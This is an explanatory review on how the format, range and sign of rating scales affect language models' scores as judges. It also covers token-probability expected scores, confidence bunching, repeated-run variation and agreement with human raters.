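The figure of 0.084 follows from the overall average of 0.098 and the two observed values at the ends. If rounding were the only cause, the share of recategorised texts would fall from 17 to 2 per cent as the scale became finer, but Jo and colleagues found that it stayed between 18.2 and 20.1 per cent at every scale length. A constant shift reproduces both this pattern and the decline in mean change. The shift of 0.08 was chosen to fit the data, so the match is only descriptive, but it suggests that the two formats disagree by a similar amount on coarse and fine scales.

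The integer prompts add verbal labels, such as "slightly toxic" for a 2 on the scale from 1 to 5, so switching from continuous to integer changes the words in the prompt as well as the permitted numbers. This is one reason the excess over rounding does not prove that a model judges differently when decimals are allowed.

The labels also complicate comparisons between ranges. For sentiment, the 3-point scale has the labels "negative", "neutral" and "positive", and the 5-point scale adds "very negative" and "very positive" at the ends. If a model rates a review as positive but not very positive, it should answer 3 on the first scale and 4 on the second. These answers normalise to 1.0 and 0.75, although the label is the same. Changing the range moved scores by 0.128 on integer scales and 0.068 on continuous ones. Rounding and labels may both have contributed to the difference. For toxicity,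 the labels run from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic" on every scale, which may be why range mattered less, relative to format, than it did for political leaning.

### Why signed scales distort toxicity

Political leaning and sentiment have opposite poles with a neutral point between them, so a scale from −2 to +2 suits them. Toxicity has only one pole, because a comment can't be less toxic than "not toxic at all". On a signed scale, the lowest number therefore has to mean no toxicity, and 0 has to mean a moderate amount. Jo and colleagues explained in their prompt that a text with no toxicity should get the lowest score.

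The models often seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" anyway. They put 12 to 22 per cent of the comments in the high category on continuous unsigned scales and 47 to 52 per cent on continuous signed scales.

Suppose that a comment has a normalised toxicity of t on an unsigned scale. A model that uses only the upper half of a signed scale starts at 0, which normalises to 0.5, and gives the comment a normalised score of

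z = (1 + t) / 2

A harmless comment's normalised score rises from 0 to 0.5, which moves it from the low category to the middle one. A moderately toxic comment, with t = 0.5, gets +1 on the scale from −2 to +2, which normalises to 0.75 and falls in the high category. Any comment with t above 1/3 now counts as highly toxic, whereas on the unsigned scale t would have to exceed 2/3. The distortion is greatest for harmless comments and disappears for the most toxic ones, so a researcher cannot correct it by subtracting a constant.

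Across the three tasks, changing the sign recategorised 24.4 per cent of texts on continuous scales but 16.3 per cent on integer scales. Verbal labels may explain the difference, because the integer scales place a label such as "not toxic" directly beside the −2. The study didn't vary the labels separately, so this explanation is untested.

A study with a single one-sided quality also can't show that one-sidedness is the cause, because toxicity might be harder to score consistently for other reasons. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had six models score texts from six datasets on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with decimals allowed on all three. They measured agreement between the rescaled scores with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when all scores on one scale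 are higher than on another. Agreement was good for toxicity but much lower for the quality of chatbot answers and summaries. Toxicity scores thus seem fairly stable when every scale starts at 0 and 0 can mean "none", although the comments and models differ from those in the other study.

The effect resembles what Schwarz and colleagues found when Germans rated their success in life. That team advised researchers to measure the intensity of a single attribute on a scale that runs upward from 0, and Jo and colleagues recommend much the same for language models. Scales with negative numbers are still in use, however, and *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) includes one among the four scales it compares.

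For questions with two poles, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analysed a survey experiment with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain. Respondents rated the impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive", either from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5. On the question about the impact on people in the world, 82 per cent of those using the −5 to +5 scale chose a number below the midpoint, compared with 71 per cent of those using the 0 to 10 scale. Negative numbers lowered ratings here but raised them in the German survey. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people used the negative numbers to signal how serious they thought the problem was. The differences in average ratings were small, at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, but they occurred on all five questions.

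### Rubrics, reasoning and the choice of model

Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference to how sensitive scores were to the scale. Jo and colleagues' rubric for toxicity separated hate and harassment, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, and described weak, moderate and strong evidence of each. The model scored each category before giving an overall score. For every element of the scale, sensitivity with the rubric was within 0.007 of sensitivity without it. With the rubric, there was slightly more recategorisation for political leaning and sentiment and slightly less for toxicity.

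More reasoning reduced the score changes only slightly. The main experiment used the lowest reasoning setting available, or the lowest that kept reasoning on. Jo and colleagues repeated it with the three open models (Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM) at two higher settings. Between the lowest and highest settings, the mean change fell by 0.009 for format, 0.006 for range and 0.016 for sign. The share of recategorised texts fell by 1.1 percentage points for format and 2.6 for sign, but did not reliably change for range. With Qwen3.8-27B, the share for range rose from 19.1 to 22.0 per cent.

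Jo and colleagues calculated how much of the variation among their 1,200 comparisons each factor explains. The pair of scales explains 40.3 per cent of the variation in mean change, and the task explains 29.7 per cent. For recategorisation, the task explains 58.9 per cent and the pair of scales only 8.9 per cent. Combinations of the two, such as a signed scale for toxicity, explain another 16 per cent of the variation in each measure. The model explains 2.6 per cent for mean change and 1.3 per cent for recategorisation, while the style of prompt explains less than 0.1 per cent of either.

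The pair of scales probably matters less for recategorisation because that measure depends heavily on how many texts lie near a boundary, which is largely a property of the task. The low figures for the model mean that the five models were about equally sensitive on average, though they did not necessarily give the same scores or change the same texts. Several of them are small, fast models, and a wider selection might have produced a larger share for the model.

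### How much would change if nothing changed?

Jo and colleagues scored each text only once per scale, with no repeat runs as a baseline. The three open models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so some scores would have changed even if the scale had stayed the same. The 95 per cent intervals all lie within 0.01 of the estimates, but they come from resampling the texts with their existing scores. They therefore measure how much the results depend on the choice of texts, not how much the scores vary between runs.

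Variation between identical runs can be as large as the effects in this study. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts and classified each outcome as a win, a tie or a loss. Running the same setup again changed 21.2 per cent of the outcomes, even at temperature 0, but moved the average score by only about one point out of 100. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one answer and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Of the evenly balanced outcomes, 43 per cent changed, compared with about 5 per cent of the clearest ones.

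Other studies have found much less variation. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model rated the same 11,020 pieces of customer feedback three times, and any two runs gave identical scores in 87 per cent of cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports ten runs at temperature 1.0 with seven open models. Among texts whose labels people disagreed about, GPT-OSS-20B changed its own label at least once for 41 per cent and Qwen2.5-14B for 6 per cent. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for 38 to 100 per cent of the variance between repeated scores.

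Yorke proposes a simple way to take this variation into account. If D(A,B) is the share of outcomes that differ between a run with setup A and a run with setup B, and D(A,A) and D(B,B) are the shares that differ between two runs of the same setup, then

excess = D(A,B) − ½ (D(A,A) + D(B,B))

In one of Yorke's comparisons, GPT-4.1 either reasoned before its verdict or gave only a label, and the label-only prompt also dropped several other instructions. The outcomes differed for 41.6 per cent of prompts. Reruns changed 21.2 per cent of outcomes with reasoning and 5.6 per cent with only a label, so the difference between setups exceeded the average rerun rate by 28.2 percentage points. Because the two rerun rates differ so much, a baseline from one scale cannot be used for the other.

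Without such baselines, it is unclear how much of Jo and colleagues' 19.2 per cent is due to the format. If identical runs recategorised 10 per cent of texts on both scales, the excess would be about 9 percentage points, and the format might have no effect on film reviews. Random variation could also explain part of the 0.053 on the 21-point scale that rounding cannot. It is a poor explanation for the results on signed toxicity scales, because random changes in both directions would not normally raise the share of highly toxic comments from at most 22 per cent to at least 47 per cent.

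### Steps of ten or any number

In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared a coarse scale with a fine one. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, information about people over 50 from a European survey and had it predict each person's answers to other questions. Two of these questions asked people for their chances of living to a certain age and of working full time after 63. In one version the model had to choose a multiple of 10 from 0 to 100, and in the other it could give any number in that range.

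Choosing from a list concentrated the answers around a few values, while the open question produced a smoother distribution. Garzón and colleagues report that the model underestimated people's average answer in both versions, and conclude that the open question worked better. However, they show the distributions only as graphs and do not quantify the difference. If the answers were evenly spread, rounding to the nearest ten would move each one by an average of 2.5 points but barely change the mean. The format therefore seems to have changed the shape of the distribution more than its average.

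The wording also differed, since only the open version explained what 0 and 100 meant. As printed in the paper, the explanation for the question about work describes both 0 and 100 as not working full time. If the model was given that text, its answers to the open version of this question are hard to interpret.

Garzón and colleagues ran a small repeat check, asking the same question 15 times for each of 30 simulated people. A single numerical answer never differed from the most common one by more than 10 per cent, and for most of the simulated people it did not differ at all. On a scale from 0 to 100, a difference of 10 points is a full step on the coarse list and four times the average error from rounding to that list.

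## Why do models use only a few of the numbers, and do token probabilities give a finer reading?

When a prompt offers a scale from 0 to 100, models leave most of it unused. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions from MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems) and TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions). With each answer, the model had to state its confidence as an integer from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92 per cent of its ratings.

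| Model | Commonest rating | Its share of ratings | Share of the three commonest | Different values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 |

A rating of 100 from Gemini 3.1 Pro was little evidence that its answer was right. Answers it rated 100 were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for all its answers.

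A model's confidence ratings can be informative even if it uses only a few numbers, as long as those numbers separate right answers from wrong ones well. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of a person who states 100 per cent for every right answer and 99 per cent for every wrong one. This person is badly overconfident, but anyone who knows the habit can tell exactly which answers to trust.

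### Changing the range

Dai and Wang changed the confidence scale in three ways. They varied its fineness, using five ranges from 0–5 to 0–100. They raised the lower bound to 20, 40 or 60 while keeping the top at 100. They tried ranges with unusual endpoints, such as 0 to 73 and 3 to 38. They always told the model that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. For each scale, they calculated what psychologists call metacognitive efficiency. A value of 0 means confidence is unrelated to correctness, and 1 means it reflects all the evidence the model had when it answered.

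| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 20 to 100 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 60 to 100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 3 to 38 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

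The 0–20 scale was best for every model, including Llama-3-8B, which Dai and Wang added for the comparison of scale fineness. Average efficiency across the seven models was 0.82 on this scale and 0.76 on the usual 0–100 scale. The gain ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B.

Raising the lower bound to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered efficiency for every model. The models did not spread their ratings over the new range. The middle 90 per cent of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3.1 per cent of the range from 60 to 100, or about 1.2 points.

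Unusual endpoints weakened the preference for round numbers but did not remove it. On the usual scale, 89 to 97 per cent of ratings were multiples of five. On the scale from 3 to 38, the share was 58 to 68 per cent, although only 7 of its 36 numbers are multiples of five. Between 9 and 21 per cent of the ratings on this scale were well outside the permitted range, so the models did not fully follow the instruction.

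### Is a scale from 0 to 20 really better?

The case for the 0-to-20 scale depends on the measure of efficiency. People's confidence usually separates right from wrong answers better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so a fair measure has to adjust for performance. At the extreme, someone who guesses every answer can't know which guesses were lucky. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed a measure called meta-d′ to make this adjustment in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*.

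Meta-d′ was designed for tasks with two kinds of item and two possible answers, such as sorting comments into toxic and harmless. The judge's sensitivity on the task, d′, is the z(H) − z(F) of signal detection theory. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, calculate d′ from the items and answers alone. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. If a judge has a d′ of 2 but its ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1.4, its efficiency is 0.7.

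There is no one-line formula for meta-d′. The software that Maniscalco provides in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* estimates it by fitting a model to counts of how often the judge gave each response to each kind of item. Dai and Wang also describe their measure as meta-d′, but the formula they print is much simpler. They count a rating as high if its normalised value exceeds a threshold, and calculate

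"meta-d′" = z(H₂) − z(F₂)

where H₂ is the share of right answers with a high rating and F₂ the share of wrong answers with a high rating. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, treat this as a separate and older measure, type 2 d′. They consider it problematic because it assumes that confidence follows two normal distributions of equal width, one for right and one for wrong answers. When that assumption fails, the result changes with a person's general tendency to give high ratings, which is the influence that meta-d′ should exclude.

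The d′ in Dai and Wang's ratio has a similar problem, because they calculate it from the same confidence ratings, split at another threshold, rather than from the items and answers. Dividing their meta-d′ for Llama 4 Maverick by its efficiency gives a d′ of about 1.8 on the 0–5 scale and 2.0 on the 0–100 scale. The model answered 76 per cent of questions correctly with either scale, so its d′ should hardly have changed.

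*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains why such a ratio is uninformative. If d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, their ratio is close to 1 by construction, and departures from 1 reflect the shapes of the distributions. Cacioli also argues that meta-d′ is not well defined for open-ended questions, such as GSM8K's, because the model does not choose between two answers.

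The threshold is also a problem because it falls in a different place on each scale. Dai and Wang used normalised thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95.

| Scale | Ratings above 0.9 | Ratings above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 to 20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0 to 50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0 to 100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

GPT-5.2's most frequent rating, 95, therefore counts as high at one threshold and low at the other, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a model gives a rating of 100 to 60 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, and a rating of 95 or more to 90 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. The formula gives 1.09 if only 100 counts as high, and 1.28 if 95 counts too. This gap of 0.19, from the same ratings, is more than twice the difference of 0.08 that Dai and Wang found between GPT-5.2's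 meta-d′ on the 0-to-20 and 0-to-100 scales.

AUROC would avoid this problem because it has no threshold. It is the chance that a right answer has a higher rating than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. Dai and Wang report it only for the scale from 0 to 100, and some of their figures contradict each other. They give Gemini 3.1 Pro an average AUROC of 0.79. But they also report that it gave the top rating to 66 to 70 per cent of its answers on each test, and that those answers were only 1 to 5 percentage points more accurate than its answers overall. At least 58 per cent of its wrong answers must therefore have had the top rating, and a right answer could at best tie with them. Its AUROC could be no higher than 0.64 on any test.

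The 0-to-20 scale's apparent improvement in calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, came mostly from how Dai and Wang grouped the ratings. When they sorted the ratings into ten bands of equal width, GPT-5.2's calibration error on MMLU was 0.082 on the 0-to-100 scale and 0.054 on the 0-to-20 scale. When they used ten groups with equal numbers of ratings, the errors were 0.051 and 0.048.

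The 0-to-20 scale may still be better, but this study is weak evidence for it. Servajean and Servajean did fit the standard meta-d′, using tasks with two possible answers and at least 10,000 sentences for each estimate. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 had efficiencies of about 0.65 to 0.90. But all the ratings used a 1-to-5 scale, so we can't determine from these results which scale is best.

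### What causes bunching?

Some numbers are far more common than others in the text that models learn from. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that "25 percent" occurs about 5 million times in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, compared with about 1 million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". A model that has learnt these frequencies will tend to favour 25 even when 24 or 26 would be an equally good answer.

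Dai and Wang also found the preference for multiples of five in the token probabilities. On the scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five had 92 per cent of the probability among Llama 4 Maverick's most likely tokens and 94 per cent among Qwen3-235B's. Bunching is therefore not just a result of setting the temperature to 0. Even at temperature 1, GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five for 88 per cent of its ratings on MMLU. This is consistent with an effect of training text, as Dai and Wang say, but the probabilities would look much the same if the model had only a few levels of confidence and attached a round number to each.

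How common a number is also can't explain why a model's favourite ratings change with the question. Licht and colleagues had five open models from 2024 rate political texts from 1 to 9, a scale on which no number is much rounder than the rest. Llama 3.3 70B rated most campaign advertisements either 1 or 8 for negativity, but its most common rating for fear of immigration in survey answers was 6. If it were simply reproducing the most common digits, it should have favoured the same ones in both tasks.

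Another possible cause is convention. People who say they are "95 per cent sure" usually mean "very sure, but not certain", rather than 95 as opposed to 94, and a model that imitates them will use 95 in the same way. In that case, the rating works more like a verbal label than a measurement, and the model may be able to make finer distinctions than its ratings show.

Finally, the judgement itself may be coarse. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models rate their own answers from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities, and reports that the ratings stayed the same when the models used a verbal scale. If the ratings came from a preference for particular digits, they should have changed with words, so this result suggests that the numbers reflect a judgement of some kind. The result is less informative about scales from 0 to 100,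 where a model has many more numbers to choose from for each level of confidence. Even on Servajean and Servajean's five-point scale, Mistral-Medium-2508 used essentially two of the points in two of the three tasks.

These causes can operate together, and none of the studies fully separates them. But if a model's judgement were as coarse as its ratings, the probabilities of the numbers it did not choose would contain no useful information, and that prediction can be tested.

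### Using all the probabilities

A researcher can use those probabilities by calculating the expected score. If k is a possible rating and p(k) its token probability, then

expected score = Σ k × p(k) / Σ p(k)

The denominator is needed because the model may also assign probability to tokens that are not ratings, such as "The". If the model assigns all the probability to ratings, the denominator is 1.

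In an invented example, a model rates the toxicity of two comments from 1 to 5:

| Comment | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | Likeliest rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 2 | 2.30 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.70 |

At temperature 0, the model answers "2" for both comments. The expected scores differ by 0.6 because the model gives more probability to 3 than to 1 for comment A, and the reverse for comment B. If it rated each comment once at temperature 1, A would get the higher rating 54 per cent of the time, B would get it 6 per cent of the time, and they would tie 40 per cent of the time.

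The expected score does not show how spread out the probabilities are. A model that puts all its probability on 3 has an expected score of 3, and so does one that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The standard deviation of the ratings, calculated from the same probabilities, would distinguish the two.

A similar calculation turns a yes-or-no question into a continuous measure:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

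If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.50, the score is 0.47. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.93, it is 0.02. (Linguists make a related comparison between the probabilities of whole sentences to test what models know about grammar.)

This measure fits well with the cut-point model. In its logistic version, with rating r, cut-point c and transition width s,

log(P(Yes) / P(No)) = (r − c) / s

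A high cut-point and a constant bias towards the word "No" each lower this value by the same amount for every text, so neither changes the order of the texts. A researcher can still rank texts by their scores even if the model answers "No" to nearly all of them. But the level of the scores is ambiguous, because a low score could come from a low rating, a high cut-point or a bias towards "No".

Token probabilities can also replace a confidence rating. Cacioli had four small open models answer trivia questions and used the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer as a measure of confidence. At temperature 1, this measure separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.85. Cacioli notes that the measure also reflects how fluent the wording is. As Servajean and Servajean point out, stated confidence and token probabilities may disagree, so researchers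 should not treat one as a more precise version of the other.

### How much does the expected score help?

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o and three small open models as judges of chatbot answers. In the simplest set-up, the model rated two answers to the same request separately, and the researchers checked whether the answer people preferred scored higher. A tie counted as half right. Across all models, tests and set-ups, the expected score was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons.

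The table gives the results for separate ratings without written reasoning on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers.

| Model | Scale | Accuracy, likeliest rating | Accuracy, expected score | Ties, likeliest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 to 9 | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 99 | 81.7% | 86.7% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 to 9 | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 to 99 | 72.0% | 79.3% | 24% |

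Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. On the 9-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same likeliest rating in 35 per cent of pairs. Within those pairs, the expected score was higher for the preferred answer 69 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent credited for a tie. This alone should raise overall accuracy by 0.35 × 19, or 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3.7 points, and the actual gain was 4.0.

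The models therefore had a preference in many of the pairs that they rated equally, so their judgement was finer than their ratings. A longer scale did not reveal these preferences, because the models still bunched their ratings on a few of the numbers. With 99 points instead of 9, GPT-4o produced slightly more ties, and the accuracy of the most likely rating fell for GPT-4o and barely changed for Llama.

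Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of using the probabilities. The most accurate method for GPT-4o lowered an answer's expected score if the probabilities indicated a risk that the answer was much worse than average, but this improved on the plain expected score by only 0.4 points on the 9-point scale. Most of the benefit seems to come from using the probabilities, whichever method is chosen.

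Licht and colleagues found that expected scores were usually better than the most likely rating for political texts too. They also asked the model which of two texts was, for example, more negative. They averaged its token probabilities over both orders of the texts and used a statistical model to convert many such comparisons into scores. This worked better than plain ratings, but expected scores did as well as the comparisons or better with far fewer prompts, as long as the prompt included five rated examples.

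Weighting by probability barely changed the scores from Llama 3.3 70B, because the model gave its likeliest rating such a high probability. The scores stayed bunched near the ends of the scale. For campaign advertisements rated without examples, its expected scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with reference scores based on people's comparisons, close to the 0.91 of Qwen 2.5 72B. However, its typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29, compared with 0.13 for Qwen. Bunching had little effect on the ranking but distorted the distances between texts. Either model could therefore be used to rank texts, but Qwen would be better for measuring how much more negative one campaign was than another.

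### When the model reasons first

Written reasoning makes the token probabilities less useful. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o explain its judgement before rating an answer, the average standard deviation of its ratings on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.101 to 0.060. The accuracy of Llama's expected scores fell from 79.3 to 72.7 per cent, which removed most of their advantage, while the accuracy of GPT-4o's fell by only 0.6 points.

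The spread narrows because the model settles much of its uncertainty while it is writing. If R stands for a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of a rating k is

p(k) = Σ p(R) × p(k given R)

with the sum taken over everything the model might have written. A single run contains only one R. Suppose that a model's reasoning leads it to a 2 in 60 per cent of runs and to a 3 in 40 per cent, and that it is certain of the rating by the time it gives one. Its expected score over all runs is 2.4. The token probabilities in any one run give either 2.0 or 3.0, and nothing in that run reveals the other possibility.

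This is a growing limitation, because many current models reason by default. Reasoning does not necessarily make judgements worse, since GPT-4o's most likely ratings were slightly more accurate with reasoning (85.1 per cent) than without it (84.0 per cent). Wang and colleagues used only one style of reasoning prompt and did not test whether averaging over many pieces of reasoning would restore the lost information.

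### Averaging repeated answers

A researcher who can't see the token probabilities, or whose model reasons before rating, can run the same prompt many times and average the ratings. At temperature 1, this average approaches the expected score as the number of runs grows. It also reflects how the model's reasoning varies between runs, which the probabilities from a single run leave out.

The disadvantage of averaging is that it takes many runs. Single ratings of comment A in the example above have a standard deviation of 0.56. The average of 10 runs has a standard error of 0.56 / √10, or 0.18, which is small enough to suggest that A is more toxic than B but not to measure the difference well. Estimating A's score to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 120 runs, while the token probabilities give the same number in one run.

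Repeating the question also adds nothing if the answers don't vary, as with most of the simulated people in the study by Garzón and colleagues. Even at temperature 1, a model that puts nearly all its probability on "95" will average close to 95, whatever finer judgement it might have. Averaging recovers only the uncertainty reflected in the model's choice of number.

### When the probabilities are missing or misleading

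Many companies hide their models' token probabilities or show only some of them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that users cannot see them for Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned the 20 most likely tokens, and Licht and colleagues found that this list typically lacked at least one of the nine possible ratings for more than 90 per cent of texts. The effect on the expected score is probably small, since a missing rating must be less likely than every token on the list. The problem is greater on a scale from 0 to 100, where 20 tokens can cover at most a fifth of the ratings.

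Numbers with more than one digit cause another difficulty. Some models write 15 as two tokens, "1" and "5", so a first token of "1" could be the start of 1, 15 or 100. The researcher then needs the probabilities of several tokens for every number on the scale. Licht and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 9 to avoid this.

The first token may also be a poor guide to the model's full answer. Suppose a model is asked whether a comment is toxic, and its answer begins with "Yes" 40 per cent of the time, "No" 10 per cent and "It" 50 per cent. Suppose also that every answer starting with "It" continues "It is not toxic". The formula for yes-or-no questions gives 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80, although only 40 per cent of the full answers would be a yes. Researchers can detect this by checking how much probability falls on the permitted answers, here only half, and by comparing the scores with a sample of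 complete responses.

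## Which scale comes closest to human ratings?

A model can rate the same answer consistently and still disagree with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97 per cent of the answers, but its scores were 28 points away from the average of nine people's scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 92 per cent and 19 points. The nine people agreed closely with one another, so the gaps were due to errors in the models' scores.

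If a model's normalised scores are identical on two scales, they may be equally wrong on both. To find out which scale is best, researchers need human ratings and a measure of how close the model's scores are to them.

### Measures of agreement

If Jᵢ is the model's score for text i, Hᵢ is the average human score, and n is the number of texts, then

signed bias = (1/n) × Σ (Jᵢ − Hᵢ)

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |Jᵢ − Hᵢ|

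The signed bias shows whether the model rates too high or too low overall. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the bias but not in the mean absolute error.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the differences between texts with the disagreement between raters:

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between raters + remaining variance)

It is 1 if the raters give identical scores. It falls if one rater is stricter than another, or if they disagree about particular texts. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar purpose:

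alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In an invented example, people's average toxicity ratings for four comments are 2, 3, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Three models rate the same comments:

| Model | Ratings | Signed bias | Mean absolute error | Ordinary correlation | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 6, 7 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| B | 4, 1, 7, 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
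| C | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 1.5 | undefined | 0.00 |

Model B is wrong by two points on every comment, but it has no bias because its errors cancel out. Model C has a smaller error than B, but its ratings can't be used to tell the comments apart, and its ICC is 0. Model A always rates one point too high, which lowers its ICC but doesn't affect its correlation, which is perfect.

### Ten models on four scales

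In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity, all on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model used four scales and three prompts of different lengths, giving 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt for each quality. All results in the table are converted to points on the 1-to-7 scale. For the bias figures, the researchers calculated the signed bias of each combination, then averaged the absolute values.

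| Scale given to the model | Bias, sentiment | Bias, toxicity | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, decimals | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The two finer scales came closer to the human ratings. Across both qualities, their average bias was 0.08 points, compared with 0.15 for the two coarser scales, and their average error was 0.44 points, compared with 0.55. Most of the difference in bias came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the models rated toxicity too high, as they tend to do on signed scales. The 1 to 7 scale had an average bias of only 0.10.

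Its larger error is mostly what we should expect from rounding. An average of ten or fifteen people's ratings is usually a fraction, such as 3.4, and a model that must answer with a whole number can't match it. Suppose that a model's errors on a fine scale follow a normal distribution and average e points. If it then has to round to whole points, and the rounding errors are evenly spread and unrelated to its other errors, its average error becomes

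√(e² + 0.053)

The 0.053 is the variance of the rounding error, 1/12, multiplied by 2/π to convert it to the same terms as e². For sentiment, rounding would raise an error of 0.325 on the fine scales to 0.40, and the observed error on the scale from 1 to 7 was 0.41. For toxicity, rounding would raise the error from 0.55 to 0.60, and the observed error was 0.61. The models may therefore have judged the sentences about equally well on all three scales without negative numbers.

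Bunching would not remove this advantage, because a model that uses only multiples of five from 0 to 100 still has steps equivalent to 0.3 points on the scale from 1 to 7.

The models agreed very closely with the human averages, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.96 for sentiment and 0.91 to 0.94 for toxicity, depending on the prompt. The people agreed less among themselves, with an alpha of 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. But the human figures compare individuals, while the models' figures compare each model with an average, in which individual quirks largely cancel out, so the gap doesn't show that the models were better judges than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses a fairer test, which compares how well the model agrees with the pooled human rating and how well one person agrees with the median of the others. It also reports that people agree much more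 about some items than about others, so a high overall score can hide poor results on the disputed ones.

### Prompts and models

Prompt length had little effect on sentiment ratings but a considerable effect on toxicity ratings. The shortest prompt only named the task and explained the scale. The longest described what the values on the scale meant, set out scoring principles and gave several rated examples. The longest prompt reduced the average error for toxicity from 0.68 to 0.50 points, a larger improvement than switching from a 1–7 scale to a 0–100 scale.

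Some of this improvement probably came from the examples, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff took from sentences that people had already rated, and which therefore showed the models how those people used the scale. The rubric that Jo and colleagues tested had no rated examples, which may be why it did not make scores more consistent between scales.

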